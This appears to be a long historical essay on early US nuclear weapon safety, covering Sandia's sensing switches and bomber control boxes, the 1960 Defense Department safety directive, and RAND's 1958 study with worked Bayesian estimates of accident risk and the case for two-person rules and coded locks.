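Stevens gives inconsistent accounts of the device's purpose. He presents it as the answer to a warning about sabotage and lists it among the defences against deliberate acts, but he also says it was meant to guard against unintended acts by friendly troops. The second account fits the contemporary evidence better. In 1961 Sandia Corporation listed sensing devices as protection against human error, but added that such protections were not necessarily as effective against someone who wanted an explosion.

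The Army objected on technical grounds. Its Picatinny Arsenal designed the adaption kit for the same warhead on the Jupiter missile. Sandia had planned for the sensing devices to close when the warhead slowed down on re-entering the atmosphere, but the kit also sensed the warhead's motion in order to arm it. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army project officer, argued that even if the devices improved safety, they might interfere with the kit at the most critical moment of the flight. His concern was reasonable, since any added switch can also make a weapon a dud.

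After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the missile programme had no time for a long dispute. Sandia's engineers turned the devices around so that they closed at launch. This gave up some protection, because the switches now stopped blocking the arming signals soon after the missile left the ground rather than at re-entry. The Air Force study group endorsed the devices on their merits. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted that they were needed.

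Sandia then set out to put such devices into all the warheads bound for Europe, a programme that cost several million dollars. Stevens became its coordinator in May 1959 and met resistance from colleagues in the project groups, who resented orders to change the inside of weapons they had designed. Some group leaders also did not want to explain to the services why a finished weapon needed a safety improvement.

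The engineers' nickname for the devices, "goofproofers", offended Air Force officers. Stevens had heard that a middle manager at Sandia was told bluntly that the Air Force had no "goof-off" personnel. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtained and published his history, says that Air Force officers told Sandia's managers this, but Stevens's text reports it as hearsay about one manager. The officers understandably took the name to mean that their men were careless, although the engineers meant that anyone who handles enough weapons for long enough will eventually make a mistake.

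Making the devices was also difficult. Sandia wanted a single model for most of the stockpile, which saved money but required parts so small that American manufacturers might not have been able to produce them. The piston's diameter had to be accurate to within 20 millionths of an inch. The effort led Willis Whitfield of Sandia to invent the clean room, but Stevens credits a supplier's method of coating the moving parts with saving the project.

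### Carlson's report and the bomber switches

On 29 July 1957 Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the AEC for a study of how to make nuclear weapons safer. Sandia gave the work to Carl Carlson, a systems engineer, but the laboratories finished answering the Klee committee first, and Carlson's report did not come out until February 1959.

Carlson started with past accidents, but there were few data and nobody understood in depth what had happened. Sandia's engineers also had no channel for learning about new accidents. Sandia Corporation confirms that there were no formal procedures for reporting accidents before 1958. Colonel John Dishuck, who chaired the Air Force study group, helped Carlson analyse the Air Force's cases. In 1958 the AEC and the Defense Department set up a joint centre at Sandia Base to coordinate their response to accidents, and Stevens counts Carlson's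 work among the reasons.

Carlson concluded that the best opportunities for improvement lay in the electrical systems of the weapon or of the aircraft or missile that carried it. Livermore preferred mechanical safing, in which a physical obstacle prevents a nuclear yield until a mechanism removes it. According to Stevens, the laboratories took about a year to agree on the text. He also recalls that an early Livermore mechanism later failed because its metal parts behaved differently in the oxygen-free interior of a sealed weapon than they had when tested in ordinary air. Sandia shared the blame for this reliability failure because its engineers had not obtained enough electrical power from the Navy to run a stronger motor. The 1961 report treats mechanical safing as a serious alternative.

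Almost every nuclear bomber had the same control box in its cockpit, the T-249, which the crew used to arm a bomb or make it safe. Carlson found two faults in it. Arming took only two simple switch movements, so a crew member could do it by mistake. And if a bomb became armed, the crew could not make it safe again without first turning a power switch back on.

Sandia proposed two changes. The first was a redesigned box, the T-249A, with controls laid out to make a slip less likely. The second was an additional switch, known as the War-Peace Switch, located elsewhere in the cockpit and wired in series with the box. One crew member operated the box, but the circuit stayed broken until another confirmed the intention at the switch. Stevens gives the switch's designation as T-280, which the National Security Archive corrects to T-380.

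At the time, Sandia designed this equipment and the services bought and installed it. The services at first declined to pay for the T-249A. Stevens attributes this to a difference in priorities between the AEC's safety advocates and the people in the Defense Department who had to acquire weapons and keep them ready, but he does not quote the services. They may have seen no reason to replace a box that worked, and General Power's 1957 letter shows how unwelcome additional checks were at SAC.

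The refusal did not last long. According to Stevens, SAC's aircraft received the new box in 1958 and the second switch in 1959. The new box therefore preceded Carlson's published report, which cannot have caused the change, although his earlier work may have. Stevens elsewhere lists the change among the AEC's safety retrofits but does not say who paid.

Carlson suggested sensing devices to prevent deliberate misuse. For weapons whose flight would not operate such a device, he suggested a locked cap over the connector that carried the arming signals. He was in contact with Fred Charles Iklé of RAND, whose *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) also proposed locks and wider use of sensing devices. Few users adopted the locked cap, but the Army fitted it to two types of missile already in the field.

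### Four hazards

By October 1961 the laboratories thought the 1959 report needed a sequel. SAC was flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock, missiles were on alert, and some nuclear weapons were with allied forces. Olson, Peurifoy and Marvin Gustavson of Livermore had drafted the new report, and Stevens took it over in August 1961 when he was promoted to Olson's position.

Sandia Corporation disputed the common view that every gain in safety reduced readiness. It argued that a safer weapon could make a higher state of alert tolerable, so the services might gain both safety and readiness. The report then sorts the dangers into four groups.

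**Spontaneous failure** occurs when a component fails with no outside cause. The laboratories considered this risk extremely low compared with the other risks, because a weapon needed several signals to detonate and because reviewers now looked at whole systems. The National Security Archive applies the phrase "never assumed to be negligible" to spontaneous failures, but the laboratories used it for failures caused by fire, impact and other outside conditions.

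The laboratories were still concerned about the "sneak circuit", in which parts that are each safe on their own combine unexpectedly. It was becoming harder for any one group to understand a complete weapon system, so the laboratories wanted a review of the complete system before any aircraft carried a mixture of weapons.

The following year, for example, the Air Force found the arm/safe switches in the armed position on four bombs that had come off alert at an overseas base. Stevens had one of his engineers, Paul Souder, investigate. After seven months, Souder traced the fault to a loose nut that had made a connection in the aircraft's wiring, bypassing the cockpit control box. The Defense Department did not send a response team because the incident was not an accident under its definitions.

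**Failure caused by the environment.** Fire, shock, radio waves, stray currents or even loud noise might make a component operate when it should not, and a crash could combine several of these. The laboratories judged the risk relatively small but would not call it negligible, because nobody could foresee every condition a weapon might meet.

They also saw that parts that disable themselves under abnormal conditions give better protection in a severe accident than more switches, which could all be damaged at once. Such parts prevent the weapon from producing the energy it needs or get rid of that energy harmlessly. For the same reason they advised against relying on any safety component that fire or radio waves were known to set off. In 1962 an urgent search of the stockpile found one type of bomb that relied on one, and the AEC took that type out of use until a replacement part was available.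 Stevens admits that designers did not fully appreciate the threat from accidents for about another six years, so the laboratories' judgement in 1961 was probably too confident.

A technician might make a mistake, such as tracing a fault with improvised equipment, connecting the wrong cable or brushing against a switch. The laboratories called human behaviour "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety". The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analyst had guessed in 1957 that human error outweighed component failure, but neither the analyst nor the laboratories had data on how often people made such mistakes.

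The accident record offers only limited support. Sandia Corporation listed the 22 accidents with real weapons that it had been officially notified of between 1950 and September 1961. About half were aircraft crashes, and the list usually does not give the cause of the crash. Five were accidental bomb releases from aircraft. Sandia attributed two of these to faulty aircraft equipment and two to human error. In one of the human-error cases, at Kirtland in 1957, a crew member touched an exposed release cable. Reese attributes that release and the other, in South Carolina, to unpinned bomb racks, and both explanations can be true.

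The remedies already in use included sensing devices, the two-person rule, wires and seals on critical switches, and orders that more than one person had to authenticate. The laboratories warned that any wire that lets a technician check a weapon from outside can also let in unwanted current, so in some cases it was safer not to check.

The laboratories considered deliberate acts by a crew that had bad information or mistook a nearby nuclear accident for an attack, by a saboteur, and by a mentally ill person, as well as the seizure of weapons in allied countries. They gave no probability for these acts, but this hazard received the most attention. They recommended coded switches for weapons on alert and for those with allied forces, tamper-resistant designs, and ways to destroy a weapon without a nuclear explosion before an enemy could take it. They also warned that an enemy might learn to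 use such controls to disable American weapons.

The recommendation on tampering nearly broke up the partnership. Stevens thought Gustavson had pushed Livermore's ideas too hard in his section and tried to cut it. Gustavson told him that Livermore would withdraw its endorsement if he kept cutting, so Stevens gave in. The recommendation appears in the report as Stevens quotes it.

Stevens's own contribution concerned the manuals. If the main protection against sabotage was that few people knew how a weapon worked, it made no sense to distribute the details widely. Under an agreement of August 1960, the most detailed manuals were to go only to a restricted group, generally at depots. Stevens checked the distribution lists for two bombs and found that the services were not following the agreement. Only 100 weapons of one type were to be built, but hundreds of copies of a manual with complete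 circuit diagrams had gone out. Field crews no longer needed such detail for repairs because they now replaced whole components.

However, one of the laboratories' recommendations was to study whether the safety criteria for low-yield weapons were too strict. The 1957 analyst had already answered this question by setting looser limits for small weapons.

### Directive 5030.15 and the engineers' vote

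On 10 June 1960 the Defense Department issued Directive 5030.15, which extended the Air Force's system of reviews to all the services. Each weapon system would have a first study early in its development, a second about 90 days before it entered service and a third within a year afterwards, with special studies when something important changed. The groups judged each system against four standards:

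1. Positive measures must prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or if a crew jettisons it.
2. Positive measures must prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching, firing or releasing a weapon without a valid order.
3. Positive measures must prevent anyone from doing any of these things by mistake.
4. Positive measures must ensure adequate security.

A positive measure could be a piece of hardware or a procedure. The standards contain no numbers. The groups at first considered Sandia's probability calculations under the first standard, but Stevens says they later relied on qualitative judgement throughout. Under the fourth standard, they checked that fences, badges and similar measures existed but left military inspectors to judge whether these were good enough, although the officers had named physical security as the main deterrent to sabotage.

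The directive's purpose was to achieve the maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Stevens says people interpreted this as a decided tilt towards safety. The wording also allows the opposite reading, in which the services first decide what they need and then pursue safety only as far as those needs allow.

The directive also required safety rules for each weapon system. A study group drafted them, and the service, the AEC and the Secretary of Defense had to approve them. Before the AEC approved them, its staff and Sandia engineers visited a unit in the field. Stevens writes that the President approved the rules, but according to Sandia Corporation the President had to approve them only if the plans allowed aircraft to fly with the weapon in peacetime.

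By then the AEC had spent two years arguing about who should vote in the study groups. Sandia's engineers had been full members from the first Air Force study and had signed its reports. At the end of 1957 the Air Force asked the AEC to keep taking part. Brigadier General Alfred Starbird, who headed the AEC's military division, agreed, but ruled that the AEC's representative could only assist, with technical support from Sandia. McRae, Sandia's president, at first accepted this but then argued for a full vote for Sandia. He tried again in September 1958, just before he left the presidency. Starbird refused and said he was concerned that Sandia was also taking full part in Army and Navy studies.

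Stevens sides with McRae and does not explain Starbird's reasons. Starbird may have feared that a contractor's engineer in Albuquerque would commit the AEC to a position before its headquarters had considered it.

An objection of principle also arose over an Army plan to have each weapon's safety judged by a subcommittee of the committee that coordinated its development. Five of the subcommittee's seven members would come from the Army. The AEC's Albuquerque office protested that people could not both promote a weapon and judge it. In line with this reasoning, the directive said that, where practicable, members should not be responsible for the weapon's design, development or production. But Sandia designed much of what the groups examined, so the rule also gave grounds for denying its engineers a vote. Sandia responded by putting its safety specialists in a different department from the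 project engineers.

A memorandum of February 1960 settled that the AEC's Albuquerque office would send a voting member and that the laboratories' engineers would advise him. If they disagreed, they were to refer the question to their superiors and take the same position in the meetings. Sandia's specialists found the work exhausting and felt that management did not value it. Many stayed only briefly, and some resigned. According to Stevens, the Sandia representative was the only technically trained participant in most studies.

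## RAND's 1958 study: estimating the risk of an accident that had never happened

The 1957 analyst used natural disasters as a benchmark for how rare an accidental nuclear explosion ought to be, but how rare it actually was remained an open question. RAND took up that question in research memorandum RM-2251, dated 15 October 1958. Iklé, its main author, was a Swiss-born sociologist who had studied what bombing does to cities. He worked with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician in his early twenties who handled the statistics. The memorandum covers both accidents and deliberate acts, and proposes remedies.

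Iklé explained his interest years later, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reposted as *Nuclear Explosion*. He wrote that deterrence could ward off a deliberate attack but could not prevent an accident or dissuade a madman. *The Theory That Would Not Die* (2011), Sharon Bertsch McGrayne's history of Bayes' rule, traces the statistical work to 1957, when Jimmie Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics who was then at RAND, was asked how likely it was that an American thermonuclear bomb would explode by accident. Madansky was the statistician on the memorandum, although Savage sometimes gets the credit for the answer. An obituary posted by Tifereth Israel, a synagogue in Greenport, New York, also credits Madansky but dates the study to 1959.

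RAND's analysts could consult classified accident files, which included crashes in 1950 in which a bomb's ordinary explosive went off. The Reagan Library censored the public copy of their memorandum before releasing it. The well-known accounts of the study explain why Madansky needed Bayes' rule but give neither his inputs nor his result. The reasoning is standard and easy to follow with invented numbers.

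### What a clean record can rule out

By 1958, thirteen years after Hiroshima, no American weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the observed rate was zero per year, per flight and per weapon. Early that year, as sealed-pit weapons entered the stockpile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk as negligible, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. They based this judgment partly on special features of the weapons, and the accident record gave them no reason to doubt it.

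Zero is a poor estimate of the accident rate because a rare fault usually stays hidden. An exposure is any occasion on which a weapon could explode by accident, such as a flight, a loading or a day on alert. If, for illustration, a fault had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the weapon at each exposure, the chance of no explosion in the first 1,000 exposures would be 0.9999 raised to the power 1,000, or about 90 per cent.

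Statisticians can use the same arithmetic to find out how large a risk the record leaves open. If every exposure carries the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* exposures without one is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If *p* were any larger, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. So 10,000 accident-free exposures rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a chance above about 1 in 3,300 per exposure, but they cannot rule out a smaller one.

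The 3/*n* figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may be far below it. Someone deciding how much to spend on locks or switches would also want a best estimate.

### Starting from a guess

Bayes' rule supplies one, but it requires a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible value of *p* seemed before the evidence came in. The rule multiplies each value's prior plausibility by the probability of the evidence if that value were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

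Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman, imagined sitting with his back to a table while an assistant threw a ball onto it. The assistant then threw more balls and reported only whether each had landed to the left or the right of the first. With each report, Bayes could narrow down where the first ball lay. According to McGrayne, most mathematicians disliked that the method began with a guess, and that when Bayes had no guess he treated every possibility as equally likely. Many statisticians in the 1950s still regarded the method as disreputable.

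For a bomb that had never exploded, though, the method had a clear advantage over counting. Any prior that gives some weight to the possibility of an accident produces an estimate above zero, however long the clean record. (A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever happens, which is a good reason not to start there.)

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* exposures without an accident, it puts the chance of an accident at the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one accident in the next *m* exposures is

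*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

This is almost exactly the number of future exposures divided by the total number of past and future exposures. If there are as many exposures in the future as there were in the past, the chance of an accident is about one half.

The next table shows the chance of at least one accident in the coming year for a force that has had 10,000 exposures in ten years, about 1,000 a year, without an accident. This record is again assumed for illustration.

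| Exposures in the coming year | If the risk is as high as the 95 per cent bound | With a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 33% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | 67% |

In this example, only the number of occasions grows from one row to the next. The weapons are just as good and the crews just as careful.

### More weapons, more chances

The expected number of accidents in a year is the number of weapons times the exposures per weapon times the chance of an accident at each exposure. The first two factors were rising in the years around RAND's study, because the stockpile tripled between 1958 and 1961 and SAC put more of its aircraft on alert. The national risk would have stayed steady only if the chance of an accident at each exposure had become several times smaller.

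By the end of 1958, the United States had only roughly 24,000 weapon-years of experience, according to the Department of Energy's yearly stockpile totals. A weapon-year is one weapon in the stockpile for one year. 1961 alone added another 22,000, nearly as many as the first fourteen years combined. An analyst at the end of 1958 who foresaw the 1961 stockpile and used the uniform prior would have put the chance of an accidental explosion in one year with a stockpile that size at 48 per cent.

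Practice could fully offset the growth in exposures only if it made *p* fall as fast as exposures rose, and nobody in 1958 had evidence that it did. Practice plausibly lowers *p* for a crew that performs the same loading every week, but growth also brings new crews, new bases and new weapon types.

An American insurer had faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Laurence Longley-Cook, an actuary, had to advise his company on the risk of two airliners colliding in the air, an accident with almost no past cases to count. He forecast between none and four collisions over ten years, according to an American Academy of Actuaries article on the profession's use of Bayes' rule. Two years later, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. His forecast would have been hard to prove wrong, so the collision is weak evidence for or against his method. The useful part of his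 advice was that a clean record was no reason for the company to leave itself uncovered.

### How much depends on the prior

No American weapon exploded by accident in 1961 or in any other year, so the 48 per cent looks much too high. The uniform prior is to blame. Actuaries have a formula that makes the problem visible. From 1918 they set an employer's insurance rate by combining that employer's own record with the experience of the whole industry:

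new rate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × wider experience

*Z*, the "credibility", lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data. The uniform prior's estimate of 1/(*n* + 2) has this form, with a weapon's own record of zero, a *Z* of *n*/(*n* + 2), and a "wider experience" rate of one half. The uniform prior therefore starts from the assumption, which no engineer believed, that a bomb is as likely as not to explode each time somebody handles it.

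An engineer might prefer a prior centred on 1 in 10 million. After 10,000 exposures without an accident, that estimate barely changes, while the uniform prior gives about 1 in 10,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, though both are compatible with the record, because with so little evidence the result depends almost entirely on the prior.

This is a serious objection to any single figure, but it doesn't show that the risk was negligible. Suppose the engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 10 million per exposure, and an outsider is 99 per cent sure that they are right but sees a 1 per cent chance that they have overlooked something and the true risk is 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 exposures without an accident, the outsider should put the chance of an oversight at about 0.4 per cent. The estimated risk is then about 1 in 2 million, nearly five times the engineers' figure, and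 about four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of an oversight. The outsider would have to be almost certain that the engineers had missed nothing to arrive at their figure, and safety reviews in those years kept finding things that designers had missed.

### Exposures that are not alike

The formulas above treat every exposure as equally dangerous. But a weapon spends nearly all its life in a bunker, and a thousand uneventful days there are poor evidence of how it would behave during an hour in a burning aircraft. Mishaps also differ greatly. The Department of Defense describes a warhead that came off its missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented. Its survival is some evidence about short falls but none about fire.

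Sandia Corporation's 1961 list had 22 serious accidents since 1950, none with a nuclear yield. If only these are counted, the same arithmetic as before shows that the chance of a serious accident causing a nuclear explosion could have been as high as 1 in 8, and the uniform prior puts it at 1 in 24. Both figures are distorted because some of the 22 accidents involved capsule weapons with no capsule inside, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Excluding those leaves fewer accidents to count and raises the upper bound.

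Counting accidents also adds less information than it seems to. Twenty-two accidents in just under twelve years is about 1.9 a year. Multiplying that rate by 3/22, the upper bound on the chance that an accident causes a nuclear explosion, gives an upper bound of about one explosion every four years. But the 22 cancels out, leaving 3 divided by the number of years. Splitting the estimate into the accident rate and the chance of an explosion per accident helps only if there is separate evidence about the second.

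People drew opposite conclusions from these events at the time. *Accidental War*, a 1962 article by Goldstein and Miller, counted some 50 known weapons failures without a nuclear explosion. According to the article, some readers were satisfied almost to the point of complacency that the services' "fail safe" techniques worked, while others pointed to the failures. Each group focused on one of the two factors in the risk. Fifty failures without an explosion are some evidence that the safeguards were good, but they also show how often the country was relying on them. Even that record would be consistent with a chance of about 1 in 17 that the next failure would end in an explosion.

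Separate evidence about the safeguards had to come from engineering. In 1957 AFSWP headquarters assembled a Safety Working Group for Teak and Orange, two high-altitude shots in the Hardtack series of nuclear tests. The group assigned a probability to each type of component failure and combined these into a probability of detonation for each stage of handling. The figures came from judgement about how reliable the parts should be, with no statistical data to support them. The engineers thought the results were so small that even large errors would not change their conclusions. That argument is reasonable if they misjudged a switch's chance of failure by a factor of ten, but not if the calculation left out a path to detonation, such as an unknown connection through the aircraft's wiring.

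Reactor engineers had run into the same difficulty. In 1950 the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee worried that the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might run out of control and explode. According to the American Nuclear Society, a demonstration that the probability of a disaster was only one in a million would have dispelled the committee's concern. General Electric, which ran the reactors, was confident that it had not understated the harm an accident would do, but this did not establish how likely an accident was.

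### Weapons that change

By October 1958 much of the stockpile's record of no accidental nuclear detonations was out of date, because sealed-pit weapons had been in production for little more than a year. Only about 13,000 of the 24,000 weapon-years accumulated by the end of 1958 came from 1957 and 1958, and many of those were still from capsule weapons. The relevant *n* was therefore much smaller than the full total, and the bound on the risk was correspondingly higher.

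Changes could also make earlier experience exaggerate the danger, as when Sandia put sensing devices into a warhead or SAC's bombers received a better control box. An analyst can give old exposures less weight than new ones, but how much less is again a judgement, and a force that keeps replacing its weapons never accumulates a long record with any of them.

Later writers on nuclear safety also distinguished a good record from a known risk. *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) contrasts the absence of any accidental detonation with the number of accidents and close calls. A weapons laboratory stated that the risk "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Stevens included the statement in his history, and the National Security Archive quoted it when releasing the history. RAND could still argue for cheap safeguards without an exact figure, because any risk within the range consistent with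 the record would have justified them. According to Madansky's obituary, his report started from the view that any risk at all could have serious consequences. The estimate mattered more for measures that were expensive or might slow a response to an attack.

### The same arithmetic applied to nuclear war

Researchers estimating the likelihood of nuclear war face Madansky's problem with even less data, because they have only years or crises to count, not thousands of flights. Lundgren, in *What Are the Odds* (2013), argues that classical statistics are "woefully inadequate" and uses Bayes' theorem instead. He estimates the chance of nuclear war at above 50 per cent over 66 years, or at least 1 per cent a year.

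A risk of 1 per cent a year is compatible with the fact that no such war happened. At that risk, the chance of 66 years without one is 52 per cent. At a tenth of that risk, it is 94 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower figure, which makes it weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

Hellman, whose analysis of the 1957 limits also led him to consider the risk of nuclear war, claimed in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* that nobody had done a risk analysis of deterrence before him. RAND's memorandum is consistent with this claim because it dealt with the explosion of a single weapon, not the failure of deterrence. Congress later ordered a study of the subject. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, which he submitted to that study, Hellman estimated the risk of a full-scale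 nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Over the 85 years that a child born today might live, that range implies a total risk of about 23 to 92 per cent. Hellman defends such rough figures in a chapter for a study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He argues that people's views of the risk differ so widely that even an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would refine the debate.

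Other estimates fall in a similar range. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collects surveys and forecasts made since 2000 and finds that they typically put the yearly risk between 0.25 and 2.5 per cent. These figures agree less closely than the range suggests because they describe different events. Experts surveyed in 2005 put the yearly risk of any nuclear attack at 2.21 per cent, while a 2008 survey gave 0.39 per cent for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. Many figures also come from experts' judgement, so they resemble priors more than measurements.

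Close calls can provide some evidence about the risk of an accident that has never happened. Bennett's *Historical Case Study*, another chapter of the Johns Hopkins study, lists thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorized detonation, and twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it. An analyst can learn from such cases which safeguards failed and which held, but can't tell from the cases alone how close each one came to a detonation. As with the 22 accidents, a longer list of near misses also lowers the estimated danger of each one proportionally, so the estimated total danger stays the same.

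The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) has a chapter on the history of these attempts. Unequal exposures are at least as serious a problem for them as for the study of bombs. Hellman uses a constant yearly rate to keep his model simple, but he estimates that the month of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 carried more than 10 per cent of the risk.

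## RAND's 1958 study: deliberate unauthorized use and the proposed remedies

A record without detonations is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than about accidents, because a person who wants to set off a weapon can look for the weakest safeguard and wait until nobody is watching, while a faulty switch closes at random. RAND's memorandum therefore also covered who could reach a weapon, what might lead someone to misuse it, and how the services could prevent this.

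In the recollection that Isegoria reposted in August 2005, Iklé wrote that until 1957 American nuclear weapons had no safety locks and a single person sometimes had access to a weapon, so that "one man alone could have triggered an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The year is odd, because coded locks did not reach the stockpile until the 1960s and his October 1958 memorandum still recommended them. His description also fits the sealed-pit weapons that arrived in 1957 better than the older capsule weapons.

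The Air Force's safety study group had relied on fences and guards to prevent sabotage. These do little against a man whose job is to work on the weapon, so RAND looked for other ways to stop him.

### How many people might be dangerous

Aronson, the psychiatrist who worked on the memorandum, had to consider how many of the men with access might become dangerous, and in what way. Iklé's recollection and Stevens's history deal mainly with the remedies and omit Aronson's findings, but later military records give an idea of the numbers.

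*Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986), by the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams, cites a 1964 estimate that about 3 in every 1,000 members of the armed forces develop a psychosis each year, in peace and in war. A person with a psychosis loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding a fixed delusion. Navy hospital figures for 1966 to 1968 are lower, with 78 new admissions for psychosis per 100,000 men each year, or slightly under 1 in 1,000. New psychiatric admissions of all kinds came to 689 per 100,000 men each year, and nearly half were for character and behaviour disorders.

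In 1975 about 120,000 people in the services were certified for nuclear weapons work. If they fell ill at the same rate as everyone else in uniform, about 90 to 360 of them would have developed a psychosis that year. Screening should have made the true number smaller, but nuclear submarine crews, whom the Navy also screened, were not obviously healthier. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, cites a study in which 3.8 per cent of crew members needed psychiatric consultation and 8 per cent of those were psychotic, or about 3 in 1,000 of the crews. Abrams does not give the period this figure covers.

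These psychiatric figures do not measure how many people are dangerous. Few people with a psychosis are violent, and a badly confused man would struggle to wire up a firing circuit. A man with a fixed delusion who is otherwise clear-headed is more worrying, because he may keep doing his job well while convinced, say, that the war has already begun. The figures also miss people who are not ill, such as saboteurs and crews acting on bad information.

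Screening people only before they start work cannot detect an illness that begins later. In 1963 Christy and Rasmussen reported that the most potentially dangerous situations in the Navy had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first given sensitive duties. Abrams quotes them in his 1986 paper and argues that the work itself can harm the people who do it. A missile launch officer could spend up to a year of a four-year tour in an underground control centre, with little to do. Submarine crews left their families for two or three months at a time and worked an 18-hour cycle that the human body cannot adjust to.

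### Two people instead of one

Iklé recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. For example, suppose that at any moment one person in 10,000 would misuse a weapon if he could. If 50,000 people each work alone, about five of them would misuse one. If the same people work in random pairs and both members must agree, the chance that both members of a given pair would misuse a weapon is 1 in 100 million, and the chance that there is at least one such pair among the 25,000 is about 1 in 4,000.

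The calculation assumes that the two people's states of mind are independent. This is reasonable for psychosis, because a delusion is usually private and a colleague is likely to find it strange. It is less reasonable for motives that spread, such as a shared grievance or belief in a false report that war has broken out.

Members of a unit can also break rules together. Abrams describes a drug ring that House investigators found inside an Army nuclear missile battalion in 1982. A married couple ran it and said that 125 others in the unit were users. Twenty-three people certified for nuclear work kept their certification because there was no hard evidence against them. Smoking marijuana is far less serious than firing a missile, but the case gives reason to doubt that a second person will always object to a violation or report it.

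The two-man rule works only if the second person is awake, understands the equipment and is able to resist. An armed man can threaten or kill his partner. Even so, the rule makes misuse harder, because an offender has to persuade or attack the second person, and either gives other people a chance to notice.

### What each remedy was meant to stop

The table lists RAND's proposals and a related measure, limits on technical knowledge, which the AEC and the services agreed on in 1960.

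| Remedy | What it takes from an offender | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock inside the weapon | The use of a weapon he already holds | Anyone who has the code, or an expert with time to take the weapon apart |
| Sensing switch | The ability to arm a warhead on the ground | A real launch or drop, or access to the circuits behind the switch |
| Screening and monitoring | His place in the job | Illness that starts later or stays hidden, and offenders who are not ill |
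| Two people for critical tasks | The chance to act alone | Collusion, threats and violence |
| Limits on technical knowledge | The knowledge of how to get around the other safeguards | People whose work requires that knowledge |

Stevens describes the RAND proposal as a lock sealed inside the warhead and calls it "perhaps the first conceptualization" of the permissive action link, the coded lock of the 1960s. Guards protect a weapon only while they are present and loyal, but a lock stays with the weapon and prevents an offender who steals it or takes over the site from using it.

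A lock inside the weapon would be harder to bypass than one on the outside. Carlson of Sandia suggested a locked cap for the warhead's outside connector, but anyone who cut it off would find the ordinary arming circuits behind it. To bypass an internal lock, he would have to open the weapon, work next to high explosive and find out which circuit the lock interrupted. Iklé visited Sandia in this period and examined the hardware its engineers were developing, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

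A lock also reduces readiness, because the weapon is useless if the code does not arrive or the mechanism jams. Power had already warned in 1957 about how long he might wait for a decision, and a lock would mean waiting for another message too.

Sensing switches were already on the way when RAND recommended using more of them, and a crash programme supplied the Air Force with conversion kits for its first long-range missile warheads by August 1959. A sensing switch detects only motion, and an unauthorized launch produces the same motion as an authorized one. The switch therefore stops someone with a battery and a few wires in a storage bunker, but it does not stop a crew that fires its missile. An online catalogue entry for Iklé's memorandum wrongly describes the sensors as blocking a weapon unless the warhead can detect that its use has formal authorization.

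Limits on technical knowledge can conflict with the two-person rule, because a partner who knows little about the equipment may not realize that his colleague is doing something wrong. A man removed from duty also keeps the knowledge he has already gained.

### LeMay and the Air Force's response

RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon. Curtis LeMay, who had built up SAC and handed it to Power in 1957, was now the Air Force's vice chief of staff. According to Iklé's recollection on Isegoria, LeMay heard of the study and "commanded a blizzard of actions to implement every one of the recommendations".

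The story seems to rest on Iklé's memory alone. Stevens does not mention LeMay in his account of the memorandum's influence. The story cannot be literally true, because no working coded lock existed in 1958 for LeMay to order, and the services opposed such locks when the laboratories offered them a few years later. LeMay could have ordered two-person control and closer screening immediately, since both needed only instructions and enough men. Iklé may have remembered prompt action on these two measures as action on all the proposals.

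The War-Peace Switch that SAC's bombers received in 1959 fits RAND's advice, but it came from Sandia's own work, so it is poor evidence that SAC was following RAND. The sensing switches are also poor evidence of RAND's influence, because the Air Force accepted them on the advice of its own study group. The lock was the only one of RAND's remedies that the services resisted, and the only one that could stop an entire crew from using its weapon without a code from higher authority.

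Stevens makes a more modest claim than Iklé. He writes that the memorandum raised attention to the risk at a national level and supported the weapons laboratories' continuing research on better hardware. He also says it led "in part" to the Human Reliability Program, but gives some of the credit to the officers of the Air Force study group. Stevens was working on warhead safety at Sandia when the memorandum came out, so he was well placed to judge its effect on the laboratories, but less well placed to know what persuaded generals in Washington. The study group had already been warning about the danger before the memorandum appeared.

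By 1960 people were publicly discussing the weakness of personnel screening. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), who had worked at RAND, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about hints, some from Khrushchev and his colleagues, that Soviet or American screening might not eliminate every psychotic.

### Who lost certification, and why

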